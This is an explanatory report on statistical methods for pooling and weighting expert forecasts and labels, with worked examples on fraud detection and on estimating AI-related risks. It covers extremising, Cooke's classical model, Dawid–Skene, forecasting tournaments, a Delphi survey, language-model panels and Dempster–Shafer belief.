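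Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove that a weighted average of differing forecasts is not calibrated, even if every expert is perfectly calibrated, because the combined forecast stays too close to the long-run average of the outcomes. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, found practical support for extremising when they tested a rule they built, which has a single adjustable parameter, on forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts geometric pooling followed by extremising among the best methods available.

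### Away from what?

Even odds are a poor reference point for a rare event, because an expert with no special information would forecast the base rate, meaning how often the event usually happens. In an example from Satopää and Ungar, it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. Pushing that average away from 50% would lower it, but it should go up, because the experts' evidence points to more rain than usual.

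Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, explain why the base rate is the right place to start. Each expert begins from it and adjusts for what she knows. An average of two such forecasts counts the base rate twice, and extremising removes the extra copy. If *b* stands for the odds at the base rate, the formula becomes:

extremised odds = b × (pooled odds / b)^a

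The table applies both versions to the three fraud investigators, with a = 1.5.

| Rule | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| Mean | 7.7% |
| Median | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.6% |
| The same, extremised from even odds | 0.7% |
| The same, extremised from a 5% base rate | 3.0% |
| The same, extremised from a 1% base rate | 6.7% |
| The same, extremised from a 0.1% base rate | 18% |

With a 1% base rate, the investigators on the whole think the bank is in more danger than usual, and extremising strengthens that view. Measured from even odds, the same three answers look like a confident "no", so extremising lowers the estimate instead. The two results differ by a factor of more than nine. The choice of starting point matters much less for a more common event. A pooled forecast of 70% becomes 78% if extremised from even odds and 81% if extremised from a base rate of 40%.

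This is a problem for the harms that most need expert judgement, because a rare harm has an unreliable base rate and a foreseen new harm has none. The organiser would have to guess the number that most affects the result. In such cases, it seems safer to report the plain pooled figure together with the range of answers. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a more formal version, in which the group's opinion is an interval, here 1% to 20%.

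### How far to push

The right amount of extremising depends on how much the experts' evidence overlaps. If they all start from the same base rate and their evidence is entirely separate, *a* equals the number of experts. Suppose the three investigators start from a base rate of 1%. The first has found nothing that changes the odds, the second has evidence that doubles them, and the third has evidence that multiplies them by about 25. If their evidence is separate, the odds rise by a factor of about 50, which gives a probability of 34%. If they had all read the same report and interpreted it differently, 3.6% would be a more sensible figure.

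Organisers seldom know how much the experts' information overlaps. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) look for a rule that does reasonably well even in the worst case. They assume that each additional expert adds less information when more is already known. They score a rule by how much it is guaranteed to improve on the base rate, as a share of the improvement that someone with all the evidence would achieve. With five experts, picking one at random guarantees 20% of that improvement, averaging guarantees 34%, and averaging then extremising (moving the average further from the base rate) guarantees 41%. The best extremising factor depends on the number of experts and approaches √3, about 1.73, for large panels.

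Neyman and Roughgarden also prove that no fixed factor is ideal both when the experts all know the same thing and when they know entirely different things. Their proofs concern plain averages and squared errors, so applying their factor to odds is an extra step they did not justify.

Shared information can even justify pulling a forecast back towards the base rate. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, a later version of Lichtendahl and colleagues' paper, reports that their method did this in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data. The method did this much more often when some forecasts were above the base rate and others were below it.

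Extremising is harder to justify for soft labels than for forecasts. Forecasters may each know something different about next year's fraud, whereas labellers all read the same message. If five labellers independently say 0.7 for "scam", they are mostly reacting to the same words, so pushing the label to 0.95 would count the same evidence several times. Extremising makes more sense if the labellers know different things, for example if one recognises the phone number and another recognises the script.

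### Cooke's classical model

All the rules so far treat the experts alike. The classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, gives more weight to those who do well on seed questions. Hanea and Nane call it the best-known method of this kind, and a fairly demanding one, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Experts answer with ranges instead of single figures, typically by giving three values that they are 5%, 50% and 95% sure the truth lies below. The analyst then computes two scores from their answers to the seed questions.

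The calibration score measures whether the truth falls inside an expert's ranges as often as she implies. If she gives 5% and 95% values, the truth should fall outside them about one time in ten. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. With ten seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would have two or more misses 26% of the time, so an expert with two misses scores about 0.26. Five or more misses would happen 0.16% of the time, so an expert with five misses scores about 0.0016. The full method applies the same principle to how often the truth falls into each part of the range.

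The information score rewards narrow ranges, because somebody who always answers "between zero and a billion" is well calibrated and useless. The analyst takes a background range wide enough to include everyone's answers and asks how much more concentrated the expert's distribution is:

information = sum of p × ln(p / r)

Here *p* is the probability the expert gives to each part of the range (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%), and *r* is the share of the background range that the part takes up. Suppose experts are estimating how many of a bank's customers will lose money, and the background range is 0 to 1,000. An expert who names 100, 200 and 400 scores 0.88, while one who names 150, 200 and 260 scores 1.71.

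An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores. If the first expert missed twice and the second five times, and these ranges are typical of them, the products are 0.23 and 0.003. The first expert gets 99% of the weight, even though the second expert's answers are almost twice as informative. Experts cannot make up for bad calibration by being confident, because calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, while information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of a few.

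Finally, the analyst sets a cut-off, and experts whose calibration score is below it get no weight. A computer program tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. Often only a few experts are left, and in some studies only one.

### Do the weights help?

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. They scored each combined forecast by multiplying its calibration and information scores, as the classical model does for individual experts. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, and their scores were typically more than three times those of equal weights.

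But this test scored the combined forecasts on the same questions used to set the weights, which gave the weights an unfair advantage. Robert Clemen raised this objection in 2008. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and tested them on the missing question. In his sample of 14 studies, performance weights won only 9 times. Coin tosses would produce nine or more wins out of 14 about one time in five.

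Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In a simple example, one expert always gives heads an 80% chance and another always gives it 20%. The coin lands on each side equally often, so the experts deserve equal weight. If the analyst removes one tails result, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast then gives the missing tails a probability of only 32%, when equal weights would have given it 50%. Removing a heads result shifts weight to the second expert in the same way, so each removal favours the expert who gave the missing result the lower probability.

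They therefore split each study's seed questions into two sets in every possible way, used one set to calculate the weights and tested them on the other. With 80% of the questions in the first set, performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur about once in a thousand times. The typical advantage shrank from more than threefold to about 1.4-fold. In one study, performance weights did worse than equal weights at every split.

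The gain also came entirely from narrower ranges. On questions not used to set the weights, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but less well calibrated. Someone who wants to know how bad a harm could get may care more about calibration. Another weakness is that an 80% split of ten seed questions leaves only two for the test. Cooke also invented the method, so he has an interest in the outcome. However, Eggstaff and colleagues' earlier analysis of 62 studies, which Colson and Cooke summarise, used a test that doesn't reward narrow ranges. The middle value of the performance-weighted forecast was closer to the truth than that of the equally weighted one in 74% of comparisons.

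The evidence thus modestly favours performance weights for quantities that resemble the seed questions. The pool of studies has grown to 49, with 516 experts, by the count of Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019). Colson and Cooke found that the weights helped most when the panel included at least one very well calibrated expert, so a panel without one has little to gain from the extra work.

### Majority vote and adjudication

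The simplest way to combine hard labels is by majority vote. If three graders are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But this gain depends on each grader being right more often than not, which is far from certain for the harmful items when a harm is new.

Suppose three graders review the company's 10,000 test messages, of which 20 are scams. Each grader recognises 40% of the scams and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless messages, and their errors are independent. A majority vote catches only 35% of the scams, fewer than a single grader would, and with eleven such graders it would catch 25%. Voting does help with the harmless messages: with three graders, it lowers the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.7%. If the company instead accepts a flag from any one of the three graders, it catches far more scams but gets many more false alarms.

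| Rule for three graders | Scams caught, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 9,980 |
|---|---|---|
| One grader alone | 8 | 499 |
| Majority | 7 | 72 |
| Any one grader | 16 | 1,423 |

Adjudication is a compromise in which another expert, usually a more senior one, reads the items the graders disagree on and decides how to label them. In this example she would read about 1,440 messages instead of all 10,000. These would include 14 of the scams, but not the four or so that all three graders missed, so she could not correct those errors. Hiding the earlier verdicts from her at first prevents anchoring here too.

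### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

A majority vote gives careful and careless graders equal weight. Cooke's approach would be to test them on items with known labels, but a new harm may have none. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that works without known labels by estimating the graders' error rates and the true labels together, using each to estimate the other. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists this method among the tools for judging how reliable individual contributors are.

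The algorithm starts with provisional labels, for example from a majority vote, and then repeats two steps:

1. Treat the provisional labels as true, and calculate the prevalence and each grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate.
2. Treat those rates as true, and calculate the probability that each item is harmful, given who flagged it.

It stops when the numbers no longer change. Here is one round for three graders and ten messages.

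| Messages | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C | Majority | Chance of a scam after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | scam | scam | scam | scam | 100% |
| 3 | harmless | scam | scam | scam | 64% |
| 4 and 5 | harmless | scam | harmless | harmless | 0% |
| 6 and 7 | harmless | harmless | scam | harmless | 0% |
| 8 to 10 | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmless | 0% |

The majority labelled three of the ten messages as scams. Measured against the majority's labels, A caught two of the three scams and flagged no harmless messages. B and C each caught all three but also flagged two of the seven harmless messages.

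Now consider message 3, which B and C flagged and A did not. If it is a scam, the chance of this pattern is 1/3 × 1 × 1. If it is harmless, the chance is 1 × 2/7 × 2/7. Multiplying each figure by the share of messages in that class gives:

- scam: 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.100
- harmless: 0.7 × 4/49 = 0.057

The probability of a scam is therefore 0.100 / 0.157, or 64%. In the next round A looks a little more reliable, because her one apparent miss now counts for less, and B and C look a little less reliable. The probability drops to 46%, then to 35%, and eventually approaches zero. The result goes against the two-to-one majority because B and C sometimes raise false alarms and A apparently never does.

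That may be correct, but the verdict on A depends on only three supposed scams, one of which is the message in dispute. Real data sets have the same problem when each grader has labelled only a few items, or many items of which hardly any are harmful. If 0.2% of messages are scams, a grader who labels 1,000 messages will see about two scams. A grader who recognises only half of all scams has a one-in-four chance of catching both and looking perfect.

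The algorithm's other weakness, which more data would not fix, is that it assumes graders make their mistakes independently. Suppose three graders, A, B and C, label 100 messages. All three catch ten familiar scams, but only A recognises ten scams of a new kind. The other 80 messages are harmless, and nobody flags them. The algorithm starts from the majority vote, which labels the new scams harmless. Measured against that vote, B and C are perfect and A, the only grader who recognised the new scams, has a false-positive rate of 11%. In the second step, the algorithm therefore gives the new scams no chance of being harmful, and further rounds do not change this. A different starting point could lead to a different answer, but nobody could tell from the labels alone which answer was right.

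### How many experts a panel is worth

Shared mistakes weaken numerical estimates too. If *n* experts' errors are equally large and *r* is the correlation between any two of them, their average is as accurate as that of a smaller number of independent experts:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula follows from the size of the error in an average. If each expert's error has a variance of v (the average of its square, when errors centre on zero), the mean of n independent answers has an error variance of v / n. If the errors have a correlation of r, the variance of the mean's error is v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n, because averaging does not cancel the part of the error that experts share.

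Ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent experts. A hundred count as 1.98, and no panel with that correlation can count as more than two. If the correlation is 0.1, ten experts count as 5.3.

Correlation between experts' judgements is hard to avoid. Lichtendahl and colleagues point out that experts often use similar models or have similar training. Experts on AI harms read the same incident reports, and graders work from the same rubric. Discussion can add to the correlation, as it may have within the two groups of SaferAI's pilot. An organiser who can pay for one more expert may therefore gain more from someone with a different background than from another good specialist of the same kind.

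Measuring *r* requires known answers, since an error is a distance from the truth, so the experts' agreement alone cannot reveal it.

### The "surprisingly popular" rule

If most experts share a mistake, averaging and voting will both reproduce it. The economist Dražen Prelec and his colleagues proposed a rule under which a well-informed minority can win. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

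A standard example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Many people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect most people to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than the group predicted, and the rule selects it.

The same rule could work for labels. Suppose ten graders read a message, and three of them recognise a line from a new scam script. They vote "scam" but expect only 20% of graders to do so, because the script is not yet widely known. The other seven vote "harmless" and expect 5% to vote "scam". The average prediction for "scam" is 9.5% but the actual share is 30%, so the rule labels the message a scam even though most graders voted "harmless".

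The rule assumes that people are in the minority because they know something the others don't. But three graders who treat every mention of cryptocurrency as fraud, and who know their colleagues disagree, could give the same votes and predictions as graders who recognise a real scam. The rule would then choose their answer and label a harmless message a scam. An organiser can guard against this by reading the minority's written reasons, which brings back some of the work of adjudication. The rule also can't identify the scam if none of the ten graders has come across the new script, because nobody will vote "scam".

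## Whether expert judgement can be trusted when no outcome can check it

No rule for combining experts' judgements can reveal that the whole panel is wrong. If the experts forecast a bank's fraud losses for next year, the organiser can later check the forecast against the accounts. The organiser can't check an estimate of the chance that AI will enable somebody to cause an epidemic this way, because such events are too rare to count and the answer would come too late to be useful.

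The usual argument for trusting experts on such questions relies on other questions that do have answers:

1. An organiser can score experts on seed questions.
2. A good score on the seed questions reflects the same skill that the uncheckable question requires.
3. People who have this skill now will still have it later.
4. The organiser should therefore give good scorers more weight on the uncheckable question.

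Cooke's performance weights and the practice of asking superforecasters about AI risk both rely on the argument that people who do well on questions with checkable answers will also do well on questions without them. The argument is strong when the checkable questions, called seed questions in Cooke's method, closely resemble the target question. Every step of it is weaker for AI harms, especially the assumption that both kinds of question take the same skill.

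### How many seed questions it takes

The Brier score is a common way to score a probability forecast. It squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that then happens scores 0.04, and someone who gives it 30% scores 0.49.

An expert's score on a few test questions mostly measures luck. Suppose one fraud investigator gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right in the long run and another gets 60%. On a test of ten questions, the weaker investigator will do at least as well as the stronger one about 40% of the time. On a test of 100 questions, this falls to about 8%. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* also estimates that it takes around 100 questions to separate skill from lucky guesses, and its author's group took nine months to work through that many. Studies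 that use Cooke's method typically have about ten seed questions, although each answer is a range, which gives more information than a yes or a no.

Rare events make scoring harder still. If a fraud does not happen, an expert who gave it 0.1% scores 0.000001 and one who gave it 2% scores 0.0004. Both scores are nearly perfect, even though the second expert thought the fraud was twenty times more likely. Organisers can get more informative scores by asking about common events, but those seed questions resemble the rare harm less.

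### Whether skill lasts

*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) defines forecasting skill as doing consistently well relative to other people over many questions. In tournaments on world politics, people who have forecast well tend to keep doing so. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says that weighting people by their track record can make forecasts much more accurate, but that extending this method to long-range questions is an open problem.

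The same review describes a less reassuring record on AI. Between 2021 and 2023, Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of how well AI models would do on standard tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The models did far better than most forecasters had thought likely. Superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while the superforecasters still guessed too low. Weighting these groups by their record on world politics would have favoured the superforecasters, even though they were the least accurate group on AI.

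### Whether skill carries over

The largest relevant test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about threats to humanity, covering periods from the next few years to 2100. By 2025, the answers to 38 short-range questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares those answers with the forecasts.

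Over all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts were on their own subjects. On the AI questions, both groups thought the actual results were unlikely, and the superforecasters were further off.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
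| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Anybody who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to get all four forecasts wrong, so these were not four separate mistakes. An organiser can't correct for them by raising every forecast about technology, because the same people were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Even forecasts of AI test scores can be too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes forecasts close to 90% for SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, but the best score at the end of the year was nearer 80%.

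Individual forecasters in the tournament also did worse than two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat "no change", and none that it beat the trend. The rules were hard to beat partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A forecaster can therefore score well by expecting little to happen, but this does not help in judging a new harm, because "no change" would be the right forecast every year until the harm arrived.

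The Forecasting Research Institute compared each person's short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-range risks, including the risk from AI. This comparison is the tournament's most direct evidence on whether short-range forecasting skill transfers to long-range questions. The correlations were close to zero, and none were statistically significant. Accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others, so giving them extra weight would have changed the panel's estimate of long-range risk very little.

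The participants may have been too similar in skill for a pattern to show. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, whereas a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. These differences support using seed questions to choose a panel, but not to decide which panellist to believe about the year 2100. Even a strong correlation between accuracy and long-run forecasts would have shown only which view the accurate forecasters held, not whether it was right.

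The next large batch of answers is due in 2030. Meanwhile, the institute runs a regular panel on AI progress and plans to identify its most accurate members and examine their other beliefs (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*). This should give better evidence on whether accuracy on one AI question carries over to another, but only for questions whose answers can be checked.

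### Testing one link in the chain

Researchers can sometimes measure facts that fall between an easy seed question and an uncheckable forecast. Two studies of biological risk did this.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters for the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

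The experts were wrong about when the condition would be met, but nobody can check the fivefold increase in risk in the same way. A year without an epidemic is 98.5% likely if the annual risk is 1.5%, and 99.7% likely if it is 0.3%. Each such year therefore favours the lower figure by a factor of only about 1.012 (0.997 / 0.985), so it would take around 190 of them to shift the odds by a factor of ten.

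*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, a follow-up by Parry, Williams and colleagues, covers forecasts that could be checked within months. An organisation called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out laboratory tasks involved in building a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results came out, 77 forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete the three core tasks.

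| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of the whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster's forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial found no statistically significant difference between the two groups of novices, and so no clear benefit from AI. The superforecasters' predictions were the most accurate, and those of the people who knew most about laboratory work were the least. Parry and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from a single result with small groups of forecasters.

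This ranking is the reverse of the tournament's. Superforecasters gave lower figures than the experts both times, which made them less accurate about AI's test scores but more accurate about novices in a laboratory. An organiser would therefore give more weight to the experts if the seed questions came from AI test scores, and to the superforecasters if they came from the laboratory trial. Predicting whether AI will help people cause harm requires knowledge of both AI's abilities and what novices can do in practice, and the organiser cannot learn from seed questions how to balance the two.

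After seeing the trial's results, 65 of the forecasters re-estimated the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found success rates of 5% without AI and 25% with it. Conditional estimates like these make experts' reasoning partly checkable, because another trial can show whether the condition holds. But they leave open whether a fivefold increase in success rates would raise the risk of an outbreak that much.

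Even the best forecasters gave little guidance on that last step. The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately put the original risk at 0.18%, not far from the panel's 0.3%. The middle half of the panel's answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. That range narrowed considerably in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the results, so some of the new agreement may have come from copying.

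### The MIT Delphi study

If no single expert has earned special trust, an organiser can ask many experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study led by researchers at institutions including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study ran three monthly rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

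The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination and fraud to AI-assisted weapons. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy or privacy.

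On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no extra measures against AI risks. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. When the experts assumed "pragmatic" and cost-effective countermeasures, their average estimates were still above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24.

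Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. The 10% line is only a reference level, and small changes to the definitions could move a risk across it. In a pilot, the financial threshold for catastrophe was $10 billion, but some risks already caused more damage than that each year, so the researchers raised it to $100 billion. The upper limit for a severe loss stayed at $10 billion, which left a $50 billion loss with no category. The three kinds of catastrophe may not be equally severe either, because the researchers suspect that a lasting authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

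The choice of experts also matters because they specialise in AI risk, and people who worry about a risk are more likely to study it and to answer a survey about it. Forecasters in earlier tournaments gave far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but these were for catastrophes that killed around 800 million people, so we cannot tell from the two sets of figures which group is better calibrated.

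Some evidence will arrive by September 2030. If all the figures for a world without extra measures were right, at least two of the 24 risks should turn catastrophic on average, because 18 × 10% + 6 × 5% = 2.1. Seeing none would be only weak evidence against the panel's figures, because there would be an 11% chance of that even if the risks were independent and no higher than these minimums. The chance would be greater if catastrophes tended to occur together, which Saeri and colleagues think likely. They also warn against treating the separate figures as an estimate of the chance that at least one catastrophe happens.

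This test works only if the world matches the scenario. If governments adopt strong safeguards, the forecasts for a world without them will never have an outcome. Someone would also have to decide whether a loss was due to AI, and whether damage to democratic norms had become catastrophic. Records can settle a death toll or a bank loss more easily than either of those questions. For intangible harms, the experts' forecasts would be checked against another expert judgement.

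### Scoring experts against other experts

Reciprocal scoring is a way to score people without waiting for an outcome. An organiser puts the same question to two separate panels and rewards the members of each for predicting the other panel's median answer. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends it as a supplement to ordinary scoring when feedback is slow or absent, including for questions like how insightful an explanation is.

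In a simple version, the penalty is the squared distance from the other panel's median:

penalty = (expert's answer − other panel's median)²

Suppose Panel A is estimating the chance that AI will help someone cause a large epidemic this decade. One panel member believes the chance is 5% but expects Panel B to say 1%. If she is right about Panel B, she receives a penalty of 16 squared percentage points for answering honestly and no penalty for answering 1%.

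The defence of the method is that she should not expect Panel B to say 1% if the evidence supports 5%. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the panels cannot talk to each other, so they need an answer they can converge on without communicating, which economists call a Schelling point. If everyone expects everyone else to try to be accurate, the most accurate answer is the natural choice.

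Reciprocal scoring rewards panels for agreeing with each other, whether or not they are right. Everyone gets a perfect score if both panels say 5%, or if both say 1% or 50%. The answer they converge on depends on what their members expect each other to think, and experts who have all read the same reports will expect each other to give the answer in those reports. An expert with private evidence of a new danger can expect a lower score if she uses it, unless she thinks the other panel has similar evidence. The "surprisingly popular" rule also uses predictions of other people's answers, but it can select a well-informed minority's answer, whereas reciprocal scoring would penalise that minority.

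Evidence suggests that agreement with others can be a useful sign of skill. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that scores based on other forecasters' answers were valid and reliable measures of forecasting talent, and that a few people chosen this way could be nearly as accurate as a much larger crowd. This is probably because crowds are usually fairly accurate, so someone whose answers are close to the crowd's is usually close to the truth.

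The same scores penalise people who are right when the crowd is wrong. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Someone who said 60% would have been almost 58 points away from them and would have looked like a poor forecaster. After AI reached that standard, that person's Brier score would have been 0.16, better than the 0.95 for an answer of 2.3%.

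Predicting peers' answers also depends more on knowing the peers than on knowing the subject. *Futures with Digital Minds*, a 2025 survey about AI systems that might have conscious experiences, partly based participants' pay on how well they predicted other people's answers. On one question, researchers who specialise in digital minds predicted that their group's median answer would be 42%, but it was 50.5%. Participants without expertise predicted 32% for their own group, which was half a point too high. The specialists' error could be due to chance, but the non-experts' result shows that a group can closely predict its own median answer even when nobody knows the true answer.

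Reciprocal scoring can encourage experts to put in effort and think about how others would read the evidence, but it cannot detect an error that both panels share. Such shared errors are the main danger when there is no record of the harm.

### Language models as panellists

A Delphi study with three rounds usually takes three to four months. SaferAI used language models in place of experts for most of its attack scenarios. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) test how far such a replacement can be trusted. They give one language model five roles, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, and another copy of the model runs a Delphi exercise among these simulated panellists.

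Lorenz and Fritz concede that they cannot check the estimates they ultimately care about, such as the chance that a criminal succeeds with AI's help. Instead, they test the panel on questions with known answers, as Cooke does with seed questions. They took three sets of results from tests of AI systems' hacking ability, removed one result at a time, and asked the panel to estimate it from the remaining results and descriptions of the systems. The panels in the main comparison ran on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

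Estimated and actual success rates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The typical error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, whereas predicting the average of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the tests and the AI systems, the correlation on two of the three tests fell below zero. Most of the improvement came from restoring the systems' names.

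That rules out the possibility that the models merely picked up a pattern in the numbers. It also shows that the seed questions mainly measured knowledge of how strong different AI systems are. Somebody could know this perfectly and still be wrong about how many criminals would use such a system, or whether a company's staff would notice them. Inferring real crime from hacking tests requires the same assumption about transfer that caused problems for human forecasters.

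Lorenz and Fritz also compared the models with people. The two expert groups in SaferAI's pilot had given answers that differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's answers were within 5 points of Group A's on average, and so at least 11 points from Group B's. Group B had doubted that much can be learned about real attacks from hacking puzzles. Language models learn from much the same literature that experts read, so GPT-5.1's agreement with Group A is not independent support for that group's answers and does not settle the dispute.

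In SaferAI's later ransomware study, the models' probabilities were close to the human experts', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often further away. Both model panels also put the ransom per successful attack below the baseline without AI. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question asked only about the payment, but most of the model panellists multiplied the two figures, which gives $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the misreading in the written reasons, reworded the question and got answers much closer to the human ones. Being able to ask the models again is an advantage, since a human panel would be hard to reconvene. But a misreading could go unnoticed if, unlike this one, it produced a plausible number.

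The comparison was weakest for the most distant forecasts. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 study in which specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050, under strong warming, both models gave a median of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' 120. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6.

A panel of five roles played by one model is also closer to one expert answering five times than to five experts. In the ransomware study, the estimates from different roles on the same model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and by only 0.5 after they had seen the summary. The same role played by two different models still differed by 4.4 points. The panellists' ranges were also too narrow, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases on the hacking tests. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at first-round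 answers and at disagreement between models to better gauge the uncertainty.

### Belief and plausibility instead of one number

In all these methods, experts give a probability, but an estimate of 20% can rest on good evidence that something happens one time in five or on hardly any evidence. Lohn (2026) argues in the CSET paper *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that experts should report how strong the evidence behind their estimates is.

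Lohn illustrates it with a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Judging from these three sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six sides certainly has a star, so the evidence for a star amounts to 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two sides certainly have no star, so up to four could have one, and he calls this 4/6 the Plausibility. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance.

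For a catastrophe, an expert would divide her judgement into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then:

- Belief = C
- Plausibility = C + I, which is the same as 1 − N

Lohn shows how to combine two experts using a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory. Suppose Expert A is 15% certain of a catastrophe and 85% certain that there won't be one, while Expert B says 20% and 80%. The analyst considers each of them only 30% reliable, so she multiplies their figures by 0.3 and assigns the remaining 0.7 to ignorance:

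- Expert A: C = 0.045, N = 0.255, I = 0.7
- Expert B: C = 0.06, N = 0.24, I = 0.7

She then multiplies each part of A's judgement by each part of B's and sorts the products:

- Catastrophe, where both say so or one does and the other doesn't know: 0.045 × 0.06 + 0.045 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.076
- No catastrophe, by the same method: 0.255 × 0.24 + 0.255 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.24 = 0.408
- Both ignorant: 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49
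- Conflict, where one says yes and the other says no: 0.045 × 0.24 + 0.255 × 0.06 = 0.026

Under Yager's rule, she counts the conflict as ignorance, which raises ignorance to 0.516. Belief is then 7.6% and plausibility 59%. Under Dempster's rule, she discards the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives almost the same result here. The results differ more when the experts claim to know more, as the table shows for the same pair.

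| What the analyst assumes about the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experts are certain there will be no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The same | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| The experts don't know | Either | 32% | 100% |

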